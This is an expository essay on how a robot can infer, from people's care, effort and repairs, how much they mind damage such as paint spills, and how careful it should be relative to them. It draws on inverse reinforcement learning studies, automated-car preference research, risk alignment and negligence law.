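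To express the harm weight in dollars, the learner also needs a yardstick, something of known value that affects the same choice. Suppose someone offers the person 20 cents for each careful trip in the first job, and the person then takes care on 95 per cent of them. The 20 cents has raised the log-odds of care from 1 to 3, so β is 10 per dollar. The harm weight is then $10 and the cost of care $0.40. Economists use wages as a yardstick for time spent on precautions, but they have had more difficulty valuing discomfort, as the seat-belt and helmet estimates showed.

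The learner would still infer the right harm weight if the person had a habit of hurrying, because the habit lowers both log-odds by the same amount and cancels out in the subtraction. However, the learner would mistake the habit for extra effort.

Other errors don't cancel. The second job might be riskier because the tin is fuller, but a fuller tin is also heavier, so care could cost more. If care costs $0.60 on that job instead of $0.40, the log-odds are 4 instead of 6. A learner that assumes equal costs and knows that β is 10 would then infer a harm weight of $6. If the costs are equal but the person believes that care prevents only half as many spills as it really does, the learner would infer a harm weight of $5.

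It is therefore better to change the harm that paint would do while keeping the work the same, for example by covering the carpet with a dust sheet. If paint on the sheet does no harm, the person gains nothing from being careful, and the log-odds of a careful trip fall to −4, or fewer than two careful trips in a hundred. This value measures the effort directly, and the difference in log-odds between the covered and uncovered carpet gives the harm.

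The learner also needs jobs in which the person is sometimes careful and sometimes hurries. When care removes ten points of risk, the person hurries on about one trip in 400. A hundred trips would probably include no hurried ones, so the learner couldn't tell whether the log-odds of care were 6 or 8. A job in which care removes three points would be more useful, because the person would be careful on 27 per cent of trips. With a hundred trips in that job and a hundred in the five-point job, the learner could estimate βL with a standard error of about 16 per cent.

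### A cliff with fourteen levels of care

In these examples, the person is either careful or not. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (Hanslope and Aitchison, 2023) lets people choose how careful to be and uses that choice to find out how bad an accident is.

Their experiment takes place on a grid of four squares by six, with a cliff along one edge and a goal at the end of the cliff. Reaching the goal earns a moderate reward, and falling off brings a very large penalty. Either one ends the run. For each move, the player chooses a direction and one of 14 levels of care. The cost of a move rises in proportion to the level c, and the chance of moving as intended is

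1 − 2^(−c)

Each level of care halves the risk that a move doesn't go as intended, and requires the same additional time and effort. At level 3 this happens to one move in eight, and at level 10 to one in 1,024.

A simplified version of the choice shows why it is so informative. Take a single move beside the cliff. Let a be the cost of one level of care, q the chance that a stray move goes over the edge, and L the penalty for falling. The player should keep adding levels as long as the next one prevents more harm than it costs. A player who stops at level c must therefore have a penalty in the range

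a × 2^c / q ≤ L ≤ a × 2^(c+1) / q

A robot can infer the penalty to within a factor of two from one choice, and 14 levels cover a range in which the largest penalty is several thousand times the smallest.

Behaviour without care levels contains much less information about the penalty. If moves never go astray, the player can walk safely along the edge, and the only sign of the penalty is that they don't step off. Once the penalty is large enough to make stepping off very rare, a penalty ten times as large would produce almost the same behaviour.

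For comparison, Hanslope and Aitchison used a maximum-entropy method without care levels, which is guaranteed to find the true reward given unlimited data. After 10,000 simulated runs, it had located the cliff and the goal but greatly underestimated the penalty for falling. With care levels, 100 runs by a simulated player who always chose the best action were enough to recover that penalty.

One of the authors then played ten runs on a keyboard, holding a key down for longer to take more care. A bar at the side of the screen showed the level of care and its cost. The inferred rewards captured how severe the penalty was but varied considerably, which the researchers attribute to the small number of runs.

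The experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of care levels, because the comparison method also inferred rewards differently, in a world where moves never went astray. The method applied to the 100 runs looked for rewards, up to a maximum of 1,000 set by the researchers, that made the chosen actions better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This may itself have raised the estimated penalty.

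The player could also see what each level of care cost and entered the level directly. The program adjusted only the rewards of the squares when learning from the human runs, so it apparently took the cost of care as given. A robot watching someone carry paint would know neither the cost nor the level. If it assumed that each level cost a tenth of the true amount, it would use the range above to infer a penalty ten times too small. Hanslope and Aitchison leave it to future work to infer care from ordinary actions, for instance from their speed.

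### Choosing what to watch, and whom

A robot that can ask for demonstrations can choose informative tasks, such as the job in which care removes three points of risk. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) propose a method for choosing such tasks in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that an expert wants the same thing in every environment, while the effects of the expert's actions differ between environments. A single environment usually determines the reward only in part, but earlier research had shown that two sufficiently different environments can determine the rest.

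The learner first watches the expert in each available environment in turn, until its estimate is reliable enough to guide the search. It then asks for demonstrations wherever it has the most left to learn. Villin and colleagues prove that doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the resulting loss in performance. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

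They suggest that a robotics laboratory could easily vary the position, weight or friction of objects. If someone is carrying a tin of paint, varying its weight would be a poor choice unless the model represents effort properly, because a heavier tin changes how tiring it is to be careful as well as how the tin moves. Using a tin with a higher rim would be better, since it spills less easily but weighs almost the same.

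Villin and colleagues also assume that the learner knows β, so it needs no yardstick. In the two carrying jobs, a learner that knows β is 10 infers a harm weight of $10 and an effort cost of $0.40. If β is wrongly set to 5, the estimates double to $20 and $0.80, but the ratio of effort cost to harm weight is still 0.04.

A reward that transfers between environments doesn't necessarily suit a different body. Villin and colleagues study how well a policy would score on the expert's own reward if the environment worked differently. That reward can include the expert's effort. A robot can substitute its own effort only if the model has separate terms for effort and spills.

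Economists separate people's preferences from the prices they face to predict how people would respond to a price they have never faced. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world and has varied little. The study inferred what people wanted from cars under the existing tax, then calculated what would happen under other rates. It found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. A robot needs to separate the cost of care from the dislike of damage in a similar way, but nobody publishes the cost of care as governments publish tax rates.

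Dynamic discrete choice, the branch of econometrics that Rawat and Rust compare with IRL, offers another explanation for behaviour that looks random. The person may choose perfectly, but based on things the observer can't see. If these unseen influences follow a particular distribution and add to the reward, the choice probabilities follow the same exponential formula as in the Boltzmann-rational model.

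A person carrying paint may be influenced by things the learner can't see, such as a sore wrist or a visitor waiting at the door. If these are equally common in both jobs, the two-task calculation still works. But if the person's wrist hurts more during the job where care removes more risk, perhaps because they do that job at the end of the day, care takes more effort in that job and the learner will underestimate the harm weight.

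Sometimes nobody in the recordings makes the best choice. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) handle this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* by giving the learner a limit on how far each person can fall short of the best. Each person's behaviour then rules out some rewards, and the learner keeps the rest.

Suppose one person always carries the tin quickly and another always carries it carefully, and each loses at most $0.20 a trip compared with the best choice. They mind spills equally, and for both of them care costs $0.40 and lowers the risk of a spill by five percentage points. The harm weight must then be at least $4, or the careful carrier would be losing too much, and at most $12, or the quick carrier would be. The true figure of $10 lies within this range, and observing more people in other situations could narrow it. Kim and colleagues prove that sufficiently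 varied demonstrators can identify the rewards even if none of them acts close to optimally.

This approach doesn't assume a particular formula for people's mistakes, but it still depends on the cost of care. If the learner used the robot's cost of $0.04, it would get a range from −$3.20 to $4.80, which excludes the true figure. The limits are also hard to set, because the designer already needs some idea of how much a spill matters to someone to say that they are within 20 cents of the best choice.

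### What a video shows

Few people will carry paint repeatedly while researchers change the tin, the carpet and the payment. Videos of people working are much easier to get. They can show how fast someone walks, where they pause, which way they go and whether they clean up, but they usually can't show how hard the person grips the handle, how tired they are, whether someone is waiting for them or what the carpet is worth. These missing facts largely determine whether someone walks fast because care is a burden or because they don't mind spills.

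Even the visible part needs interpretation. Steinhardt and Evans point out that video frames don't separate what a person did from the situation they were in, so the learner needs another model to recognise actions, and that model adds its own assumptions. They give the example of a pilot who reflexively hits back at an attacker, which may or may not reflect his values. Similarly, a sudden movement of the paint carrier's arm could be a deliberate correction, a reflex or a stumble.

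Online data also tends to contain short records of many people and few long records of any one person. Suppose 73 per cent of the trips in a collection are careful. Everyone might be careful on 73 per cent of their trips, as in the first carrying job. Or 73 per cent of the people might always be careful and the rest never, because some own good carpets and others old ones. In the second case, the robot should treat different owners' carpets differently, but it can't tell which case it is in from one clip per person. The two-task calculation has the same problem if different people do the two jobs.

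Verghese and Atkeson trained a real robot partly on such material. For each task, they took clips from two large collections recorded with head-mounted cameras, and trained a model to predict how points on the relevant objects would move from one frame to the next. The robot then practised the task, and its reward at each step was

sum over points of max(cosine of the angle between predicted and actual movement, 0)

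A point adds one to the reward if it moves in the predicted direction and nothing if it moves at right angles or backwards. The robot started with ten remote-control demonstrations and practised for 100 attempts, which took between an hour and an hour and a half.

| Task | Before practice | Reward from object movement | Older reward based on time to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 45% | 77% | 23% |
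| Fold a cloth | 45% | 73% | 8% |
| Wipe a counter | 40% | 57% | 22% |

The older method made the robot worse at all three tasks. In one failed attempt, the robot missed the microwave handle but pulled back as if holding it. The older method still gave the attempt some reward, while the new one gave none because the microwave hadn't moved.

The new reward is less useful for learning how much people dislike damage, because it ignores how far an object moves in each step. The prediction model also receives time as a fraction of the whole task, so the halfway point has the same value whether the person took ten seconds or a minute.

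Verghese and Atkeson have good reasons for this. People in the videos hesitate, get distracted and interrupt one job to do another, and a method that counts frames treats everything before the interruption as further from the goal. But people also pause to let the paint settle, and for inferring what risks they accept, that pause is evidence of care. The reward has no term for the time and effort the pause took or for the harm it prevented.

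The reward also covers only the objects that matter to the task, so knocking over a vase while opening the microwave would not reduce the robot's score. That may be acceptable when the aim is to learn to open the door. The experiments didn't test how the robot handled fragile things nearby.

Other recent systems make more use of speed. Oh and colleagues set the robot's pace from human timing, so they keep some of the evidence that Verghese and Atkeson remove, but they compare only durations. A person who slows down because a tower of blocks might fall and one who slows down because their arm hurts would give the robot the same timing. Moon and colleagues speed up hesitant demonstrations, but timing alone can't show which hesitations serve no purpose. To use timing from either method as evidence about harm, a robot would also need an estimate of how much of a burden care was for the person.

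### An intact vase

The condition of a room can provide evidence that no recording contains. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that arrives in a room where a person named Alice has been living. The robot considers what she might have done earlier under each possible reward, and favours rewards that would probably have left the room as it is now. In one simulated room, Alice sends the robot to a door and forgets to mention a vase on the way. The robot infers from the unbroken vase that she has been avoiding it, and goes round it too.

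This evidence can be strong. Suppose Alice has passed the vase 100 times, and each pass has a 5 per cent chance of breaking it if she is careless and a 1 per cent chance if she is careful. The vase would have a 0.6 per cent chance of surviving all 100 passes if she is careless and a 37 per cent chance if she is careful, so finding it intact multiplies the odds that she is careful by about 60.

The robot can infer much less from the vase about how much Alice would mind losing it. If going round it takes two cents' worth of her time and lowers the risk of breaking it by four percentage points, she should do so whenever she would mind losing the vase more than losing 50 cents. The intact vase is therefore as consistent with a harm weight of 51 cents as with one of $500. If the robot also underestimates the cost of the detour to her, even its lower limit will be too low.

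An object's position also matters. In another simulated room, the vase stood far from any route Alice was likely to have taken. Its survival was therefore not evidence of her preferences, so the robot gave the vase almost no weight and broke it.

Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, explain that the most informative features of a room are those that take effort to maintain. A vase in a busy room stays intact only if people take care around it, whereas dust gathers on it whatever its owner wants. However, the reward in their method depends only on the state of the room, not on Alice's actions, so it can't represent her effort as something she dislikes.

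This becomes a problem when she hasn't made the effort. As Shah and Krasheninnikov note, if Alice's room is messy, the inferred reward will give the robot no reason to tidy it. But she may dislike the mess and find tidying too much work. A robot that doesn't get tired would then leave the room messy, even though she would be glad to have it tidied. They suggest that a robot should ideally ask her when its instructions conflict with what it infers from the room, though their method adds the reward from the instructions to the inferred one.

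Shah and colleagues also found that one state of a room can fit more than one preference. In a test with a battery-powered toy train, one of two batteries was gone and the train was still running. The robot inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she didn't want batteries, because it could hardly tell the two apart from the evidence. It still correctly put the remaining battery in the train, but the mistake would matter if someone later asked it to look after the batteries.

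### Cleaning up and answering questions

A robot can learn more about the size of the harm from repairs. When a person starts scrubbing a carpet, the spill has already happened, so their choice doesn't depend on how likely they thought a spill was or how they feel about gambling. If they scrub for 17 minutes and remove the stain completely, the harm is those 17 minutes of work, or about $10 at one cent a second. If they leave the stain because cleaning would take 17 minutes, they probably mind the stain less than the scrubbing. If some of the stain remains after scrubbing, the harm is the scrubbing plus whatever they would give up to be rid of the rest.

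The robot can compare the minutes a person spends scrubbing with the seconds they spend walking slowly without putting a price on their time, as long as a minute of one is about as unpleasant as a minute of the other. If the robot instead used the time and effort it would need to scrub, it would repeat the original error. It also has to know who is cleaning and why, because a decorator may scrub a client's carpet to avoid an argument.

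Ordinary video collections mostly record successful attempts, so they may contain few repairs. Verghese and Atkeson also cut the parts of clips in which the objects needed for the task are out of view. If the task were carrying the tin, this would remove a long scrub that came after the person had put the tin away.

A robot can also ask people what they prefer. In *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a person ranks videos of a task, and the robot uses the rankings to learn which parts of the picture matter. In one example, a kitchen robot should always keep away from an expensive espresso machine. In a simplified version of this task, 150 rankings of three videos each were enough for the robot to do about as well as one that had the true reward. A program simulated the person's answers, though, so the test doesn't show how consistently real people would rank the videos.

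Rankings have an advantage over demonstrations because the person doesn't have to carry anything. Someone who is too tired to carry a heavy tin slowly can still say they would prefer the robot to do so. But if one video shows a spill and the other doesn't, the person's choice shows only that they dislike spills. To learn how much they dislike them, the robot has to ask them to choose between, for example, a quick trip with a spill and a clean one that keeps them waiting for ten minutes.

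Questions about small risks are less promising, since answers in the Swedish road-safety survey barely reflected how much a device reduced the risk. It may be better to ask about damage that has already happened, such as how much the owner would pay to undo a stain. If the owner, who also did the two carrying jobs, says $10, the robot has a dollar value for the owner's dislike of the stain, which it lacked before. Multiplying $10 by the ratio of 0.04 gives $0.40 as the owner's cost of a careful trip, which the robot can replace with its own cost.

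## How careful the robot should be

Suppose the owner of the carpet has told the robot that a stain is as bad as losing $10. A person who carries the paint takes 46 seconds of extra care and spills on 2 per cent of trips. Care costs the robot $0.001 a second instead of the person's $0.01, so by the same formula it should take 92 seconds and spill on 0.2 per cent. The argument for this stricter standard has five premises:

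- A spill is as bad when the robot causes it as when the person does.
- The robot's $0.001 is the whole cost of a second of care, because the person no longer makes the effort.
- A second of care reduces the risk as much for the robot as for the person.
- The owner wants the lowest total of care and expected damage, and doesn't value their own standard for its own sake.
- Nobody but the owner can lose anything.

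If a robot's spill is worse than a person's, the robot should be even more careful, but only slightly. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, point out that an unexpected failure could both break a vase and lose the owner's trust. If lost trust doubled the harm to $20, the robot should take another 14 seconds, at a cost of 1.4 cents. This premise affects the result less than the others do.

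### Whose time the robot spends

Suppose a decorator is waiting for the paint, and each second of waiting costs them $0.01. A second of the robot's care then costs $0.011 in total, and the best accepted risk is

0.011 / (0.05 × 10) = 2.2 per cent

The robot should take 44 seconds of extra care, two fewer than the person. If it took 92 seconds instead, it would prevent another 20 cents of expected damage per trip but use 53 cents' worth of time, nearly all of it the decorator's. The robot should count everyone's costs, not only its own. With two people waiting, the best accepted risk is 4.2 per cent, about twice what the person accepted when nobody was waiting. If the robot can set out early enough that nobody has to wait, the best accepted risk is 0.2 per cent again.

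Transport economists also count everyone's time. *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a presentation by the US Department of Transportation, gives the example of a level crossing that delays 1,000 cars a day by two minutes each. With 1.52 people per car and each person's time valued at $21.80 an hour, or about 0.6 cents a second, the delays cost about $403,000 a year. According to Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, federal guidance doubles the value of time that public transport passengers spend waiting, to about 1.2 cents a second. These values would put the robot's best accepted risk at 1.4 and 2.6 per cent, so one cent a second is a reasonable assumption for the decorator.

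Self-driving cars show that excessive caution can inconvenience other people. Robohub's *Waymo's left turns frustrate other drivers* (2018) describes the company's neighbours in Arizona, who were fed up with vans that hesitated before turning left. More recently, Waymo made its cars "more confidently assertive", as the journalist Katherine Bindley explains in WRVO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025). A manager told her that cars that are too passive can disrupt traffic. People have since seen the cars change lanes without signalling. Waymo says its cars have 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, but that figure doesn't show how much safety, if any, the earlier hesitation provided.

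### A steadier arm and an expensive one

A robot's skill affects k, the rate at which care reduces the risk. In the examples so far, k is 0.05 for both the person and the robot. Suppose a steadier arm doubles the robot's k to 0.1. If nobody is waiting, the robot should take 53 seconds of extra care and accept a risk of 0.1 per cent, which makes it faster and safer than the robot with a k of 0.05, which takes 92 seconds. A robot with a shakier arm and a k of 0.025 should take 156 seconds and accept a risk of 0.4 per cent.

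Differences in skill also make it unclear whether copying the person means taking the same time or spilling as rarely. If the shaky robot took the person's 46 seconds, it would spill on 6.3 per cent of trips, three times as often as the person. It would need 92 seconds to spill as rarely as the person.

When the robot's care costs $0.05 a second and k is again 0.05, its lowest total cost is $1.69 a trip, with 14 seconds of extra care and a 10 per cent risk. The person's total is only $0.66, so the person should keep carrying the paint, provided that their cost of one cent a second includes the value of whatever else they could be doing. Counting the ordinary crossing time would widen the gap, because those seconds also cost more when the robot does the job.

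Skill can make up for the high cost of a robot's time, because the total cost depends on the cost of a second divided by k. If k were 0.25 for the expensive robot, nine seconds of extra care would reduce the risk to 2 per cent and the total cost to $0.66. If its arm were any steadier, and k therefore higher, the robot should take over.

The cheap robot should do the job even when the decorator is waiting. Counting the decorator's time, the robot's trip costs $0.71 and the person's costs at least $1.04. The person's figure of $0.66 leaves that time out.

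### How cautious people want machines to be

The owner may not want the level of care that gives the lowest total. They might prefer the robot to be exactly as careful as they are, or more careful than the calculated level. The most direct evidence comes from automated cars.

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) asked 15 students to drive a simulated 9.6-mile route. In a second session, the students rode in four automated cars on parts of the same route. One car drove aggressively, one drove defensively, one repeated the student's own driving, and one repeated another student's. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that the students wouldn't recognise their own drive. They scored how defensive each drive was, using measures such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in turns.

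Overall, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. However, the difference was significant in only two of the four tests, and in another they preferred a less defensive style than their own. In that test, several students had driven more defensively than the defensive car but preferred the car's style. One complained that a car had left "more than I would have probably", although the car was repeating the student's own driving.

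In each test, 80 to 93 per cent of the students preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46 to 67 per cent were wrong about which style that was. An owner who tells a robot to carry the paint "the way I do" may therefore be unhappy if the robot copies them exactly.

Passengers may prefer defensive cars because they get the safety without the effort of paying attention, though they still lose the time. Basu and colleagues instead point to earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when they weren't in control. If lack of control is the reason, people would want extra caution from a machine even if it took them as much time and effort as driving carefully themselves. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

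*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) found a similar preference in a simulator that moved like a real car. Its 32 participants rode along a winding country road in clear weather and in rain. They gave a passive style an average of 3.95 out of 5 for trust and 8.34 out of 10 for satisfaction, compared with 3.55 and 6.96 for a replay of their own steering. But a car that kept to the middle of the lane scored almost as well as the passive one, with 3.89 and 7.94, so people may have disliked the unevenness of their own steering rather than its riskiness. All the styles had the same target speed, so the results don't show how much delay people would accept for a more cautious ride.

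Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* describes a study in which people who trusted AI and self-driving cars wanted a car to drive as they did, rather than more cautiously. If trust grows with experience, fewer people might want extra caution.

There is less evidence about household robots. Sheidlower and colleagues showed online participants real test results for robots doing kitchen tasks, and asked whether they would be comfortable with such a robot at home. People were more comfortable with robots that had higher success rates. In a smaller study, 14 people watched a robot arm put soup cans on a shelf. One worried that it would drop a can on their ceramic floor, and three said that a robot should be roughly as capable as a person. Others asked how fast it could work. In *Text2Interaction* (2024), 18 people chose settings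 for a robot that handed them a screwdriver while they waited. Half chose the intermediate setting and half the expert one. The paper's interpretation is that they generally preferred a faster robot.

People may not recognise a robot's care. In *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a study of a coffee-making robot, some people mistook the robot's tight grip on the cups for an error, although its designers had chosen that grip to hold them reliably.

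A robot can respect its owner's attitude to risk without accepting the same risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two roles for an AI system. A proxy represents its user and should take on the user's risk attitude, while a tool only has to produce good results, so its developers can set or limit its risk attitude. Suppose the owner treats every chance of a spill as twice as large as it is. If they carried the paint themselves, they would take 60 seconds and accept a 1 per cent risk. A robot proxy with the same attitude, but for which care costs only $0.001 a second, should take 106 seconds and accept a 0.1 per cent risk, a tenth of the owner's.

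If the owner tells the robot to hurry, though, the robot shouldn't insist on 106 seconds for the owner's own good. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a definition of paternalism as interfering with someone's autonomy without their consent because you believe it will benefit them. An owner who misjudges the risk may want a warning, but can still decide to risk their own carpet. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a set of tests for robots that adapt to their users, includes "speed up", "slow down" and "keep away from wine bottle" among the preferences a robot may have to follow.

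### A neighbour's vase

A person who carries paint across their own carpet saves time but risks staining it. If their robot carries the paint past a neighbour's vase, the person still saves time, but the neighbour bears the risk. The robot can't tell from the care its owner takes at home how much the neighbour would mind losing the vase, or whether they would agree to the risk.

Suppose a break would be as bad for the neighbour as losing $100, and care reduces the chance of a break in the same way as it reduces the chance of a spill. If nobody is waiting, the robot should take 138 seconds and accept a risk of 0.02 per cent. If it instead accepted the 0.2 per cent risk that is right for the carpet, it would save the owner less than 5 cents a trip but cost the neighbour an average of 18 cents.

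Even 138 seconds doesn't make the trip fair, because the neighbour gets nothing in return for the risk. The owner could ask for consent or promise to pay for any damage. Full payment would leave the neighbour no worse off and, as in Shavell's model of liability, give the owner a reason to have the robot take the best amount of care. But money may not make up for a broken heirloom, so the robot should take another route unless the neighbour agrees. The neighbour also needs to know the risk they are agreeing to. If they have only seen the owner carry things past the vase, they haven't agreed to the expensive robot's 10 per cent risk.

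Negligence law also holds carriers to reasonable care rather than to their own standard. On the $10 carpet, Learned Hand's test doesn't require a person to spend 92 seconds instead of 46, because the extra care costs them more than the 18 cents of damage it prevents. The same care would cost the robot less than 5 cents, so the test would require it. The robot's operator could then be negligent if the robot took only as much care as a reasonable person would. But a court might instead compare the robot with an ordinary careful person, and Hand's test doesn't specify whose cost of care to use.

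Clatterbuck and colleagues also limit how far a machine should follow its user's attitude to risk when other people are in danger. Some drivers are happy to go 30 miles per hour over the speed limit, but it would be unacceptable to give them an automated car that did the same. For decisions that affect several people, or someone whose risk attitude is unknown, they cite the philosopher Lara Buchak's view that we should adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. If the most cautious reasonable person counted risks at three times their real size, the cheap robot would need only another 22 seconds of care, costing 2.2 cents.

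### Copying, exceeding or asking

In practice, the robot may not know the harm weight. Suppose it has seen a person take 46 seconds of extra care, but doesn't know what each second cost them. The carpet might be an old one with a harm weight of $2 or a good one with a harm weight of $18, and the robot considers these equally likely. It can copy the 46 seconds, take 92 seconds, or ask about the carpet and then take the best amount of care. The average costs per trip are:

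| Policy | Cheap robot, nobody waiting | Cheap robot, decorator waiting | Expensive robot, nobody waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the 46 seconds | $0.25 | $0.71 | $2.50 |
| Take 92 seconds | $0.11 | $1.03 | $4.63 |
| Ask, then take the best care | $0.10 + question | $0.59 + question | $1.34 + question |

If the cheap robot doesn't ask and nobody is waiting, it should take much more care than the person did. If the decorator is waiting, copying the person is almost exactly right, but only because the decorator's time happens to cost as much as the person's care did. The expensive robot should take less care than the person. If it can't ask, it should take 14 seconds, at an average cost of $1.69.

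Copying can also help when the person knows something the robot doesn't, such as which floorboard is loose. It then makes sense for the robot to slow down where the person does, even if it chooses its own pace elsewhere.

When care takes little time and effort, overestimating the harm weight is better than underestimating it. If the true figure is $10 and nobody is waiting, a robot that assumes $100 loses about 3 cents a trip through unnecessary care, while one that assumes $1 loses 13 cents through extra spills. With the decorator waiting, the robot that assumes $100 would lose 31 cents a trip. Excessive caution could even fail to prevent spills, because an owner tired of waiting may carry the tin themselves at the usual 2 per cent risk.

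Whether a question is worth asking depends on how often the robot can use the answer. With nobody waiting, knowing which carpet it is saves the cheap robot about one cent a trip. If the owner takes ten seconds to answer, at one cent a second, the question costs ten cents and pays for itself after about ten trips. With the decorator waiting, the answer saves 11 cents a trip, so the question pays for itself on the first trip. For the expensive robot, the answer saves 35 cents compared with taking 14 seconds on every trip.

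Robots can also wait longer for an answer when many ask at once. Stanford CIS, a Stanford centre for law and technology, quotes Waymo's account of a power cut that left traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars could treat the dark junctions as four-way stops, but sometimes asked for confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 of these junctions in a day, and so many cars asked at about the same time that some had to wait. A robot that has to carry paint should therefore ask about the carpet before it starts the job.

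Asking is most valuable when the robot needs permission as well as information. Watching can't establish that the neighbour accepts the risk to the vase, and a lack of complaints isn't permission. In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (Barnard, Galvez Trigo and colleagues, 2025), people gave instructions to a "robot" that was really a human actor. They reacted less strongly to its errors as they saw more of them, which the researchers suggest could mean either acceptance or resignation.
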